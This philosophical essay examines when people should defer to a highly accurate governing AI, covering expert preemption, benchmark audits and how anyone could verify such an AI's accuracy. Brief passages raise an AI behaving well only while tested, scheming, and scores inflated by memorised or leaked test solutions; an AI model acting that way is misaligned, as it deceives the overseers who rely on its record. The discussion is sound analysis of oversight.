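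Grundmann rejects this solution. Once the observer knows about the red lamp, no number of red-looking widgets can show him that the lamp isn't red. In the same way, he argues, medical reasons that the doctor's judgment has set aside can't show that the doctor is no authority. He proposes instead that an expert's judgment sets aside only reasons that belong to the expert's field. The patient can still use logic, knowledge from other fields and what he knows about the opinions of other experts. If doctors prescribed pills by the thousand, the patient would surely have heard about it, so he can infer that his doctor is in a minority. Grundmann works through eight outrageous judgments and finds that a layperson can reject six of them without using the reasons that the expert's judgment sets aside. In the difficult cases, the layperson lives in a community cut off from outside experts, and Grundmann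 accepts that it could then be rational to take the pills.

He also warns against rejecting a judgment merely because it seems absurd. In the Monty Hall puzzle, a game-show contestant picks one of three doors, and the host opens another door that he knows has no prize behind it. Switching to the remaining door raises the chance of winning from one third to two thirds, yet in studies about 85 percent of people don't switch. An AI far more accurate than people would probably give many correct answers that look just as wrong.

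Grundmann's solution works less well for a governing AI that everyone follows. The patient avoids taking the 4,000 pills because he knows that other doctors disagree. If all the other doctors defer to the same AI, they will repeat its judgment, and a mistaken prescription will look like medical consensus. Many of the AI's mistakes also won't look outrageous. A sensible health service might replace home visits with telephone checks, for example. Leonard argues that absurd advice can show that a physician is no longer reliable enough to count as an expert, but that an intern's ordinary disagreement can't, because it only slightly lowers the physician's apparent reliability.

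In *Preemption and the Problem of the Predatory Expert* (2021), Lackey later objected to both the original and the modified versions of preemption with a case in which the expert is the danger. A doctor might abuse a patient during an examination and tell her that this is standard treatment. If she has to set aside her reasons for doubting him because of his judgment, he is protected from the person best placed to notice the abuse.

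Grundmann could say that she knows firsthand what she felt, since his view doesn't let a doctor overrule a patient about her own pain. But whether the examination was proper treatment is a medical question, and if the doctor persuades her to keep quiet about it, she won't find out what other doctors think. On the total evidence view, her sense that something is wrong at least counts against the doctor, although it may not count enough if she thinks very highly of his medical knowledge. The governing AI in the argument isn't a predator, but the people who rely on it can't know that from its accuracy alone, because a predatory expert could also have an excellent record.

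### When the authority is an AI

Philosophers disagree about whether an AI system can be an authority. Ferrario and his co-authors deny that AI systems have expertise, while Rico Hauswald allows that some could be artificial epistemic authorities. *Epistemic Deference to AI* sides with Hauswald. One reason to deny that an AI qualifies is the view that an authority must have beliefs and be able to communicate its reasons. Premise 1 doesn't depend on who is right, because people should trust a tide table about the tides even though it has neither beliefs nor expertise.

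*Epistemic Deference to AI* argues that the usual objections to preemption apply with more force to AI than to human experts. Users may assume that an impressive system has already considered whatever they know. People in a misguided community may find it harder to see what is wrong with its beliefs if AI systems also select what they read. An AI also shows none of the hesitation or self-doubt that might make users cautious. And if it gives a verdict without reasons, a doctor who lets that verdict replace her own reasoning no longer has an argument she understands for what she concludes.

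Some of these problems depend on how people design the system. Current AI systems can state probabilities and write long explanations, although an explanation may not describe how the system reached its answer. The loss of understanding is harder to avoid, and Jäger makes a similar complaint about preemption by human experts. He says good teachers want pupils to see where their own reasons go wrong, not to swap those reasons for the teacher's opinion. Lackey likewise thinks experts should act as advisers, like expert witnesses whose testimony a jury weighs, and should be able to answer challenges. An AI that worked this way would have to answer the nurse's question about the telephones, so her question would reach someone even if she then accepted the answer.

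*Epistemic Deference to AI* recommends deferring by default to an AI that qualifies as an authority. It lists four conditions under which a user should withhold deference or reconsider it:

- The question lies outside the domain in which people have validated the AI.
- There is evidence that the AI is systematically biased or keeps making errors.
- A comparably reliable person or AI disagrees with it.
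- The user has independent reasons that the AI plausibly did not consider.

The paper presents this as a total evidence view, but a preemptionist could accept most of it. Grundmann also makes exceptions for questions outside the expert's field, evidence the expert lacks and cases where most other experts disagree. When none of the four conditions applies, the user defers, as preemption recommends. According to the paper, few current systems would easily qualify as authorities, because they would need sustained accuracy, continuing reliability checks and a way for users to notice when one of the conditions applies.

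### Whether a defeated reason can still count against the AI

The most important question for finding errors is whether a reason that no longer counts against the AI's verdict can still count against the AI's reliability. The nurse might accept that a budget line is right and still treat her doubts about it as weak evidence that the AI does badly on questions involving telephones.

According to the dogmatism paradox, due to Saul Kripke and Gilbert Harman, someone who knows that a claim is true also knows that any evidence against it is misleading, because it points towards something false. It seems reasonable to ignore evidence that one knows to be misleading, so anyone who knows anything could apparently ignore all future evidence against it, which can't be right. The standard answer is that new evidence can destroy knowledge. Suppose a woman knows that her car is parked outside, and a neighbour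 then tells her that a truck has just towed it away. Even if the neighbour is mistaken, she no longer knows where the car is, so she can't use what she knew before to dismiss what he says.

This answer works well for strong evidence, but one person's doubt about a very accurate AI's answer is weak evidence, since she may be right in only about one in 250 of their disagreements. If she knew that the answer was correct before she doubted it, she probably still knows it afterwards. She may therefore conclude that the doubt was misleading and disregard it. If she does this every time, her doubts never accumulate into stronger evidence.

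If she kept count of her disagreements with the AI, together they could be strong evidence of a fault. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that the AI has a fault that makes it right only 70 percent of the time on questions about telephone care, and that otherwise it is right 99.9 percent of the time on them. Suppose also that she is right 80 percent of the time and that their errors are independent. She would disagree with a sound AI on about 20 percent of these questions and with a faulty one on 38 percent. A single disagreement raises the chance of a fault only from 1 percent to about 1.9 percent, but if she disagrees on 38 of 100 such questions, the chance rises to about 98 percent.

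That calculation takes her accuracy for granted. If she were right only 62 percent of the time on questions of this kind, she would disagree with a sound AI just as often. So the count shows that either she or the AI is doing worse than expected, and somebody would have to check some of the answers to find out which.

In Grundmann's example, white widgets under a red lamp look as red as red ones, so a widget's appearance is a useless reason for judging its color. The nurse's doubts are more informative, because she has them more often when the AI is wrong. A preemptionist can allow for this by saying that the AI's judgment sets her reasons aside only for the question it has answered. Grundmann's stricter version doesn't let those reasons count against the expert's authority either. But he could perhaps treat a tally of disagreements as evidence from outside the expert's field, like information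 about what other experts think.

The tally is useful only if she writes down her opinion before deciding who is right. If she defers first and then marks every disagreement as her own mistake, her notes will show 38 mistakes by her and none by the AI.

For similar reasons, people who mostly follow an AI might rarely notice when one of the four conditions in *Epistemic Deference to AI* applies. According to the paper, its approach should keep experts engaged because they have to watch for these conditions. But an expert who consults an AI on 100 questions a year will meet one mistake a decade on average if the AI is right 99.9 percent of the time. She could learn from a published list that a question lies outside the AI's validated domain, but someone has to check the AI's answers to find recurring errors. A comparable authority can disagree with the AI only if that authority hasn't also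 adopted the AI's judgment.

People are also unlikely to find evidence that the AI has missed unless they are still gathering evidence themselves. Lackey points out that someone who treats an expert as an authority has no need to look for evidence beyond what the expert says. The nurse is no longer likely to come across it by chance either, because the AI has ended the home visits where she could see which patients couldn't manage a telephone.

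## Whether people could know that the AI is more accurate

All the reasons for deferring discussed so far assume that the person has good grounds for thinking the source is more accurate than she is. Premise 2 assumes that people have such grounds for trusting the governing AI. The nurse has them because auditors checked a sample of the AI's old decisions. Real people could have them only if somebody could do that checking, and it is doubtful that anyone could do it for some kinds of question.

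### How a novice can recognise an expert

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked how a layperson can decide which of two disagreeing experts to believe. A scientist can judge a colleague by comparing the colleague's claims with her own opinions. A novice has no opinions on the subject, or doesn't trust the ones he has, and some philosophers had concluded that his trust must be blind. Goldman disagreed. He thought a novice could have reasons to believe that an expert has good reasons, without knowing what the expert's reasons are. He listed five kinds of evidence:

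- the arguments each expert gives, and how well each answers the other's
- agreement from other experts
- ratings by people who assess experts, including degrees and licences
- the experts' interests and biases
- their track records

A novice usually can't tell whether the premises of an expert's argument are true. But he can notice when one expert rebuts every point and another leaves some unanswered, which Goldman counts as some evidence that the first knows more. Goldman adds that quick, smooth answers are an unreliable sign of knowledge, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses give them too. This warning applies even more to AI systems, which can write fluently on almost any subject whether or not they are right.

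Agreement from other experts is worth less than it seems if they copy one another. Let H be a claim that expert X believes. Goldman showed that a second expert, Y, adds evidence for H only if

P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H is true) > P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H is false)

A guru's devoted follower fails this test because he believes whatever the guru believes, so both probabilities are 1. Someone who follows the guru 80 percent of the time, whether or not the guru is right, also fails it. Likewise, a thousand doctors who have adopted an AI's diagnosis add no evidence for it. Agreement from other AI systems may add some evidence, but less than their number suggests if they learned from much the same material.

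An outsider can find out about interests and biases more easily. Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs, which found that 38 percent of the reports sponsored by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 percent of those sponsored by drug companies. An AI has no salary to protect, but its developer has products to sell and may also pay for the tests. For example, the research organisation Epoch AI made FrontierMath, a widely used benchmark (a fixed set of test questions for AI systems). Epoch AI disclosed in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that OpenAI had commissioned 300 of the questions, owned them, and could see the solutions to all but 50, which Epoch AI had held back. This doesn't show that any score is wrong, but a careful novice would want to know about it.

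An AI's ratings are mostly test scores and certificates from evaluators. These are evidence of accuracy only if the evaluators can tell right answers from wrong ones. Track records, which Goldman thought might be a novice's best evidence, depend on the same ability.

### Why a track record needs outcomes that people can check

To find out whether an expert has usually been right, a person needs some other way of knowing the truth about the questions the expert answered. Someone who has that is already close to being an expert and has less need of one. Worsnip, in *Deference to Experts*, credits this difficulty with track records to Elijah Millgram and C. Thi Nguyen.

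Goldman answers that a question can be hard at one time and easy later. In 2000, hardly anyone could say whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone standing in the street there on that day will be able to tell. If an astronomer keeps making such predictions and they keep coming true, people who know no astronomy can conclude that she knows something they don't. The same goes for a mechanic whose repairs work. He is unlikely to have succeeded by luck, because most of the countless things he could have tried would have left the car broken.

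Some of a governing AI's predictions are easy to check. If it forecasts how many heart patients will be back in hospital by March, anybody with the admissions figures can check in April. A budget decision, such as replacing home visits with telephone checks, is harder to assess because auditors have to compare the results with what would have happened under the visits. If the AI keeps the visits going in a few randomly chosen districts, the auditors can compare those districts with the rest. If the region ends all the visits, they have to estimate how well the visits would have worked, and the AI's record then depends on their judgment.

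A little arithmetic shows how much it depends on them. Suppose the AI is right with probability *a* and the auditors with probability *c* on yes-or-no questions, and their errors are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = *ac* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *c*)

If the auditors are right 95 percent of the time, even a perfect AI would agree with them on only 95 percent of questions. An AI that agreed with them on 98 percent, over a large sample, would have to share some of their mistakes. So the nurse can accept 98 percent as the AI's accuracy only if the auditors are right at least 98 percent of the time. That is possible where they have the benefit of hindsight, but hard to believe where they have only their own opinion about what would have been best, since nurses answering the same questions scored 70 percent.

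Confirming that errors are rare also takes a lot of checking. If an AI made a mistake once in every 50 decisions, a random sample of 150 would contain no mistakes only about 5 percent of the time. To rule out an error rate of 1 in 1,000 with the same confidence, auditors would need to find no mistakes in about 3,000 decisions, and make none themselves while checking. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR, a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do on their own, reports the length of task at which a system succeeds 50 or 80 percent of the time. It doesn't report a figure for 99 percent, partly because that would take many more tasks and the result would be much more sensitive to broken tasks.

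The record also covers only one version of the governing AI. If the developer replaces it, the auditors have to start again or assume that the new version is at least as good. That assumption is reasonable as a first guess, and Goldman allows a similar inference from proven experts to the people they train. But a version that is better on average can still be worse at some tasks, and nobody will have 3,000 checked decisions from the new version to identify them.

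### What happens when the checker is weaker than the AI

In 2026, the people who test AI systems ran into several of these difficulties at once. FrontierMath is a set of original mathematics problems whose writers supplied the answers. Expert mathematicians reviewed every problem, and when Epoch AI had a random sample reviewed a second time, about 1 problem in 20 needed correcting. In May 2026, a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that Epoch believed most of the flags were valid. The following month Epoch released a new version, which addressed errors in 42 percent of problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. Epoch corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed 12.

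The earlier estimate of 1 in 20 may not have counted exactly the same kinds of error, but it was probably far too low. Anyone who relied on the old answers would have marked some correct solutions wrong. Suppose that on yes-or-no questions an answer key is right 95 percent of the time and an AI 99 percent of the time, and that their errors are independent. When they disagree, the key is wrong about 84 percent of the time, so most of the AI's apparent mistakes would really be mistakes in the key.

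The episode is also encouraging in one way, because an AI helped find the errors and Epoch planned a thorough human review before publishing new scores. Confirming a mistake that someone else has pointed out is often easier than finding it, so people can use an AI to improve the tests they give it, as long as they can understand what it found.

Software tests have scored AIs both too low and too high. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real programming tasks in which automated tests decide whether an AI's repair works. Three experts reviewed each task in 2024. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second review of 138 tasks that one of the company's models couldn't solve reliably. At least six engineers examined each task, and they found serious flaws in 59.4 percent of the 138. In one, the tests required a function name that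 the task description never mentioned, so many good repairs failed. OpenAI also found that every leading model it tried could reproduce details of some tasks or their official solutions, so the models must have seen these in training.

The faulty tests lower an AI's score, while the leaked solutions inflate it. The audit found about 82 flawed tasks among the 500, so someone who solved all the others without having seen the answers might score only about 84 percent. The best published score was already 80.9 percent. OpenAI's models had also solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible, in at least one case with the help of remembered release notes. At that point, a higher score could reflect either better programming or more memorized material.

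OpenAI recommended that developers switch to another set, SWE-bench Pro. It then audited that set too, and its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30 percent of the tasks were broken and withdrew the recommendation. In the audit, AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, marked 200 of the 731 tasks as broken, and human engineers marked 249. The two groups differed most over tests so lax that an incomplete repair could pass. The engineers gave this as the most common problem for 9.4 percent of the set, and the AI-assisted reviewers for 4.1 percent. These figures don't show which group was right, but lax tests are the flaw that inflates an AI's score, so it would be unwise to leave the search for them to AI agents alone.

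METR had too few hard tasks. In May 2026 it added a warning to its results that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. (The hours are how long a task takes a human expert, and the AI usually works faster.) METR (2026) had expanded its set to 228 tasks in January, of which 31 took people 8 hours or more, and METR (2026) noted in a March analysis that none took longer than 30 hours. With so few long tasks, the estimate for a strong system depends heavily on which ones happen to be in the set and on the curve METR fits to the results. METR can therefore tell that such a system is very good, but can't measure very precisely how good it is.

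More expensive tests can avoid some of these problems. The First Proof project gives AI systems research problems they haven't seen before, and mathematicians referee the proofs. Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences reported that 30 mathematicians spent two days in June 2026 refereeing the answers to ten problems. The best model got 6 of the 10 right (Castelvecchi, 2026, *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test*). Later models may well do better, but even ten out of ten wouldn't rule out an error rate of one in four, and expert refereeing is too expensive to do for a large sample.

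In mathematics, weak checkers can also certify a much stronger prover. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) presents 68 problems that were unsolved as of August 2026, written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. People only have to make sure that the formal statement matches what they meant, which is much easier than proving it, and they don't need to know the answer in advance. Premise 2 would be easy to establish if public decisions came with proofs of this sort, but no system like Lean exists for decisions such as health budgets.

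These cases suggest that people can know an AI is more accurate than they are without knowing how much more accurate. None of them shows that people are more accurate than AI, and in several the AI was probably right and the people's answers were wrong. The size of the gap hardly matters to most people, who should side with the AI either way. But as the earlier table showed, a specialist who is almost never wrong when she feels sure should overrule an AI that is right 98 percent of the time and believe one that is right 99.9 percent of the time. The people best able to correct the AI therefore most need a precise record of its accuracy, which is hardest to get when the AI is very good.

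### From questions people can check to questions they can't

Many of a governing AI's decisions will never have a clear outcome. People would have to reason that the AI is nearly always right when they can check, and so is probably right when they can't. This can be a good inference. If a geologist keeps correctly predicting what a drill will bring up, it is sensible to trust her about rock that nobody will ever drill, because she uses the same knowledge for both.

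Inferring an AI's accuracy on uncheckable questions from its accuracy on checkable ones is less safe when the two call for different abilities. AI systems' abilities are uneven. METR (2026) reported in January that they can manage tasks of similar length in mathematics and software, but only tasks 40 to 100 times shorter in work that requires looking at a computer screen. Nobody would have guessed this gap from the results in mathematics and software, and METR found it because people could check the screen-based tasks too.

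There is also reason to expect AI systems to be most accurate where people can check them. Developers can train a system to get answers right only if they can score the answers, and customers complain about mistakes they can see. In his essay for Redwood Research, Greenblatt expects companies to solve most of the problems that show up in short tasks with easily verified results, leaving those that appear in long, conceptually difficult work. Suppose people can check 90 percent of an AI's decisions, and it is right on 99.9 percent of those but only 80 percent of the rest. Its published record would be excellent, but about 96 percent of its mistakes would be among the decisions nobody can check.

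A more radical worry is that the AI might behave differently when it is being tested. Bostrom warned that an AI with bad goals could behave well until people could no longer stop it, so a long run of good behaviour would prove little. Danaher, in *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters*, compares this argument with the sceptical theists' defence of belief in God. Some suffering seems to serve no purpose, and critics infer that it probably serves none. Sceptical theists reply that humans know too little about the possible purposes to draw that conclusion. Danaher points out that both arguments block an ordinary inference from how things seem to how they are, and that such arguments can prove too much. If no amount of good behaviour in tests could count in an AI's favour, it is hard to see what evidence could.

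The governing AI in the argument is honest, but its record can't show that, just as a good record couldn't rule out that the doctor was predatory. People would need other evidence, such as an understanding of how the AI works. *Evaluating expertise* describes a similar choice between judging an expert only by her record of right and wrong predictions and examining what makes her accurate. The second method helps when there is no record, and it gives a better idea of how far her expertise extends. With AI, it requires researchers to understand the system's internal workings well enough to tell how it reaches its answers on both kinds of question.

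Greenblatt discusses how people might test AIs on work that is hard to check, such as deciding on an overall strategy for managing AI risk. He assumes for this purpose that the AIs aren't scheming and that the tests aren't misleading in other ways. Even then, some of the testing has to establish that good performance carries over from work people can check to work they can't. He suggests several things that would help:

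- Testers could develop an expensive but fairly accurate test, use cheaper ones from day to day, and go back to the expensive one now and then.
- They could prefer methods of improving the AI that they understand and have some prior reason to expect to work. An AI that developers have adjusted until it passes a particular test may have learned only to pass that test.
- They could try out different ways of weighing evidence in situations where the answer is known, giving the AI only limited information and seeing what it would have predicted.

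The last idea is more promising for AIs than for people. Developers could in principle build an AI that never learned how a war ended and then ask it to forecast the ending, but nobody can make a historian forget it. Greenblatt says the difficulty is finding test situations similar enough to the real questions. He also notes that tests would have to be smaller in scale than real use, and that some actions are too dangerous to try even once.

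A simple way to test the inference would be to train an AI only on questions that are easy to check, and then try it on questions that are hard to check. If it did well, its ability would have carried over at least that far, but we would still be assuming that it carries over to questions we can't check at all. Greenblatt thinks tests could give developers a fair amount of guidance for improving their systems, but he doesn't expect them to provide high assurance. He would also expect a mess if developers had only a few months, because the work depends on human judgment that is difficult to speed up.

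His target is lower than premise 2 requires. He wants AIs with judgment about as good as top human experts', and he would rather people deferred to those than waited for much smarter ones. Experts can at least discuss such an AI's work as they would a colleague's. They would find it much harder to show that an AI was far better than all of them at questions nobody can check.

### Why an AI's own verdicts can't certify its record

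People who can't check the AI's answers might ask the AI to check them. Philosophers call it bootstrapping when someone relies on a source to show that the same source is reliable. In Jonathan Vogel's well-known example, a driver trusts her petrol gauge without any evidence that it works. One day it reads full, so she concludes that the tank is full and counts the reading as correct. After a hundred days she has counted a hundred correct readings and concludes that the gauge is extremely reliable, although she has never looked in the tank.

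The driver's perfect record is no evidence that the gauge works, because a broken gauge would have produced the same record. By Bayes' rule, a result that was certain either way gives her no reason to change her mind about the gauge. She is in the same position as someone who counts the guru's followers. Stewart Cohen raised a closely related problem, which he called the problem of easy knowledge. If people may trust a source before they know it is reliable, they seem able to learn far too easily that it is reliable.

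Nobody would be persuaded by an AI's high rating of its own budget, but auditors in the nurse's region could rely on such a rating without noticing. Suppose they judge the telephone checks by how many patients reported a problem, and take the figures from the AI's own software. If the nurse is right about how the software logs unanswered calls, the checks will look like a success. The auditors would be comparing the AI's decision with another of its judgments while believing they were comparing it with the facts. The same would be true if they asked the AI to estimate how the patients would have fared with home visits.

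Using a different AI as the auditor is better than having an AI audit itself, provided that the two don't make the same mistakes. People can also detect some of an AI's mistakes without knowing the right answers. If it gives conflicting answers to the same question in different words, at least one of them is wrong. Consistency is much weaker evidence of accuracy, because an AI can give the same wrong answer every time.

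Greenblatt's proposal also relies on what he calls bootstrapping, although he means a practical process in which the first AIs that people defer to would improve their successors and decide whether to hand over to them, even if humans found the analysis very hard to verify. If people have good independent evidence about the first AIs, they have some reason to trust those AIs' assessments of the next ones, so the process isn't circular. But each handover adds a chance of error. If every generation has a 2 percent chance of wrongly approving its successor, the chance of at least one wrong approval in ten handovers is about 18 percent, and asking the tenth generation whether this had happened wouldn't help much.

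### Whether accuracy about facts shows accuracy about values

With questions of value, it isn't clear that there is anything to check the AI's answer against. In the earlier example of a £2 million saving that leads to 40 readmissions, people can check next year's figures to see whether the AI was right about the money and the patients. But no later event will settle whether the saving was worth the readmissions in the way that an eclipse settles an astronomer's prediction.

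Michael Cholbi calls this difficulty the credentials problem. People who know the answers to hard moral questions don't need a moral expert. Those who don't know the answers can't tell whether a supposed expert's advice is correct, and so can't tell whether she is an expert. Cholbi thinks the problem remains even if moral experts exist. Checking whether a person lives by her own advice doesn't solve it, since people can faithfully follow bad advice.

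Nguyen describes a more general class of subjects, which he calls cognitive islands, where a person needs expertise to recognise an expert. A subject is an island if outsiders have no test for expertise in it and it isn't connected to another subject for which they do have a test. He warns of a trap, though he doesn't conclude that people on an island are helpless. Someone with poor judgment picks advisers who share it, learns from them, and becomes even more confident in choosing similar advisers. People who rated an AI's moral judgment by how often it agreed with them could easily fall into this trap. They would rate an AI highly for sharing their blind spots and mark it down wherever its judgment was better than theirs.

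Whether people could know that an AI is more accurate depends largely on Nguyen's second condition. If accuracy about facts is good evidence of accuracy about values, people can test an AI on facts and trust it on both.

There is a serious case that an AI could be more accurate than people on moral questions. Many moral disagreements are partly about facts. People argue about whether a punishment deters crime, whether an animal feels pain or how a policy will affect the poor, and they often change their minds when they learn the answer. Defenders of slavery relied on false claims about the people they enslaved. Many moral mistakes are also failures of consistency, such as condemning a rival for something one excuses in a friend, and an AI that is good at reasoning should be good at spotting them. Danaher has some sympathy for a stronger view. He thinks that if there are objective moral truths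 that can be verified, a more intelligent being is more likely to discover and act on them.

However, a person can know every relevant fact, reason perfectly and still care about the wrong things. Danaher's paper discusses Bostrom's claim that almost any level of intelligence is compatible with almost any final goal, using the example of a brilliant machine that wants only to make paperclips. Such a machine needn't contradict itself or be wrong about any fact. Human experts show a milder form of this gap between knowing the facts and knowing what matters. Worsnip points out that an economist who knows which policies maximise national income has no special knowledge of whether a country ought to maximise it, and that knowing how a virus spreads doesn't make an epidemiologist an expert on how to weigh the risk of infection against children's schooling.

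Both sides seem to be partly right, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose that a decision is right only if the facts and the values behind it are both right, that these are independent, and that there is a correct answer about the values. A person who gets the facts right 80 percent of the time and the values right 70 percent of the time makes the right decision 56 percent of the time. An AI that also gets the values right 70 percent of the time, but the facts 99.9 percent of the time, makes the right decision about 70 percent of the time, so its knowledge of facts alone makes it the better judge overall. But if the person gets the values right 90 percent of the time, she makes the right decision 72 percent of the time, slightly more often than the AI. If she took the facts from the AI and kept her own values, she would be right about 90 percent of the time.

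Nobody has accuracy figures for judgments about values. Researchers could give an AI only books written before 1800 and see whether it came to condemn slavery. If it did, that would be some evidence that good reasoning about facts leads to better values. But the experiment could test only for moral improvements that people today already recognise, and Bostrom's reason for deferring was that today's views are probably wrong in ways people don't recognise.

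The credentials problem also applies to the nurse's own judgment, so she can't show that she is the one who gets values right 90 percent of the time. But premise 2 requires her to know that the AI is far better than she is, and she can't learn that from the auditors' record when the question is the value of 40 readmissions.

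## What a person who defers can still object to

Suppose the first two premises hold for questions of fact, so the nurse comes to agree with the AI that telephone checks are the better use of the money. She can no longer sincerely call the budget line wrong, but people can accept every forecast the AI has made and still sincerely object in other ways. The nurse might write that she would have kept the visits if the choice had been hers. One of her patients might write that he can't hear the telephone, or that he misses the company. A neighbour might write that nobody asked the region whether an AI should set its budget.

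### Reporting an impression one no longer trusts

Someone who defers can hold two opinions on the same question. Her own impression is what she would conclude from her own evidence and reasoning, leaving aside what the AI says. Her settled view is what she believes after considering everything, including the AI's judgment.

Lewis, in *In defence of epistemic modesty* (2017), defends a very strong form of deference. He thinks a person's own convictions should almost always count for no more than those of one other equally capable person, and for practically nothing beside an expert's. He compares the layperson's brain to a sundial and the expert's to an atomic clock. Someone who has read the clock learns almost nothing more about the time from the sundial. On his view, laypeople can still speak up. He separates a person's "credence by my lights" from their "credence all things considered"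 (a credence is a degree of belief), and thinks the first is usually more helpful to report in public.

His reason is that some opinions otherwise get counted more than once. Suppose Adam thinks a claim is 80 percent likely, and Beatrice and Charlie each think it is 40 percent likely. The average is about 53 percent. If Beatrice hears Adam's opinion, moves to 60 percent and reports only that, the average of the three reports rises to 60 percent because Adam's opinion is counted one and a half times. With a governing AI, the average could reflect only the AI's opinion, as it did with the thousand doctors who had all adopted an AI's diagnosis.

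The EA Forum's entry *independent impression* matches Lewis's two credences to independent impressions and all-things-considered beliefs. People who use this distinction often advise keeping track of both, saying which one you are reporting, and acting on the all-things-considered belief. A nurse who followed this advice would make the telephone calls as the budget requires and tell the auditors that she would have chosen otherwise.

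A person's own impression is surprisingly hard to define. *Six Roles for Inclination*, a philosophy paper, calls it an inclination and treats it as a judgment that sets some evidence aside, like the judgment of jurors who must ignore a video they have seen because the police had no warrant. In the paper's example, Ash works out that the answer to a logic problem is p, then sees that Violet, a better logician, has written not-p. Ash still gets p whenever she tries the problem, but her inclination isn't a belief about what the problem supports. She knows that the problem supports the correct answer, which Violet probably has, so she should believe that it supports not-p. Her inclination also isn't what she would believe if she hadn't seen Violet's answer, because she might be someone who panics when she works alone and gets no answer at all.

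Ignoring a piece of evidence also means ignoring whatever depends on it. In one of the paper's examples, Ash finds that a formula is true on every line of its truth table, so she calls it a tautology. Violet disagrees, and Ash begins to suspect that she has misremembered what "tautology" means. She should leave that suspicion out when she gives her own impression, because Violet's disagreement is her only reason for it. If the disagreement instead made her recheck her work and she found a slip, her impression would really have changed, because she could see the right answer for herself.

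The nurse decided that the AI had probably allowed for the unanswered calls, and her only evidence was the AI's record and its verdict. If an auditor asks for her own impression and she says, "I was worried about the telephones, but I expect that's in hand", her answer includes the AI's opinion. Her own impression is that the problem isn't in hand. People may find it difficult to separate their own impression from the AI's opinion, especially months after accepting a decision.

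### Whether such a report is sincere

One objection is that a sincere assertion is supposed to express a belief, and the nurse doesn't believe that the visits should have stayed. Dang and Bright (2021), in *Scientific conclusions need not be accurate, justified, or believed by their authors*, list several philosophers who hold that people should assert only what they believe, and others who set a higher standard, such as knowledge.

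The nurse can meet even the higher standard by labelling her impression as an impression. "Before I saw the AI's answer, I would have kept the visits" is a claim about her, and she knows it is true. A defender of premise 3 could reply that it is not an objection, because it doesn't say that anything is wrong with the budget. That is correct under the argument's definition of an objection, but it doesn't help the defender. An auditor who receives the labelled report has as much reason to recheck the line as if she had sent the same opinion as an angry complaint.

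Some philosophers think people can go further and argue for a view they expect to be false. In *Philosophy Without Belief* (2019), Barnett notes that philosophers disagree about nearly everything. If they take one another's opinions seriously, few can be confident in their own theories, but many want to defend those theories sincerely. He suggests that a philosopher's views should be the ones that seem right to her when she ignores how many colleagues agree. For example, Pat finds the arguments for physicalism, the view that everything is physical, convincing. If most of the profession turns to dualism, the view that the mind is not physical, she would be wise to bet on dualism, but she is still a physicalist. She can defend physicalism with arguments in which she sees no flaw. If she had to defend dualism, she might feel that she was tricking her audience.

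Dang and Bright find the same thing in science. From 1907 to 1912 the physicist William Henry Bragg argued in print that X-rays and gamma rays consist mainly of material particles, each a positive and a negative charge bound together. He knew that the evidence on balance was against him. In 1910 he wrote to Arnold Sommerfeld that he didn't want to be dogmatic about the idea, which just seemed to him the best model available. In 1912 an experiment with crystals settled the matter against him by showing that X-rays diffract as waves do. Dang and Bright don't think he did anything improper. A field progresses when researchers put forward hypotheses that others can test, and it would lose many of those if everyone waited until they believed their own conclusions.

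Dang and Bright's permission covers only what scientists tell one another in journals and at conferences, and they say that testimony to policy-makers must meet a different standard. A letter from the nurse to auditors who read hundreds of such letters, and know how to discount them, is fairly close to a journal article. A television interview in which she calls the cut a mistake is too different, because viewers would assume that she believes it. Dang and Bright also mention Lackey's "selfless assertions", in which a speaker doesn't believe something but properly asserts it because it is reasonable to believe. These don't help the nurse either, because the AI's record makes it unreasonable to believe that the line is wrong.

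Acting on one's impression is similarly limited. Barnett imagines 50 doctors, of whom 45 think that drug X works better and five, including Holly, prefer drug Y. In the past, the larger group has been right nine times out of ten. Holly should give her patients X, but it may still make sense for her to do her research on Y, because the group learns more if somebody studies Y.

Voting is harder to classify. In Barnett's main example, one member of a five-person logic team is right 90 percent of the time and the other four 75 percent, with independent errors. If everyone copies the best member, the team is right 90 percent of the time. If each member votes for their own answer and the majority decides, the team is right about 93 percent of the time, so the weaker members should vote for their own answers even when they think those answers are probably wrong. But if the best member is an AI that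 is right 99.9 percent of the time and the other four are people who are right 80 percent of the time, majority voting lowers the team's accuracy from 99.9 to about 97.3 percent. *Six Roles for Inclination* accepts that weaker members should defer when the gap is this large. People who are much less accurate than the AI shouldn't let their impressions outvote it, but they can still report those impressions to someone who will decide what to recheck.

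### Who would bother to speak

The nurse can send her letter, but she gains little from it. Suppose a wrong budget line costs the region £20,000, rechecking a line costs £500 and always shows whether it is wrong, and writing the letter takes an hour that she values at £20. A random line has a 2 percent chance of being wrong, so rechecking it is worth £400 on average, which is less than it costs. Her disagreement raises the chance to about 4.5 percent and the value of a check to about £900. The letter therefore leaves the region roughly £380 better off, after subtracting the cost of the check and her time. In a region of half a million people, her share of that is less than a tenth of a penny.

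If the AI were right 99.9 percent of the time, her letter would raise the value of a check to only about £47. Even a public-spirited nurse might then keep her impression to herself, unless the auditors could learn more from many such letters taken together.

Lewis admits that modesty can be parasitic in this way. If everyone just weighed up other people's opinions, nobody would discover anything, much as index funds rely on other investors to work out what shares are worth. He answers that people can investigate a view they expect to be wrong. He quotes the economist Scott Sumner, who calls himself a worker ant nudging his profession towards the truth with his own conclusions, but thinks that a dictator with his views should carry out the consensus policy. Unlike an economist, though, a district nurse can't build a career on independent conclusions. Lewis also concedes that most people may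 be unable to spend their lives on ideas they expect to fail.

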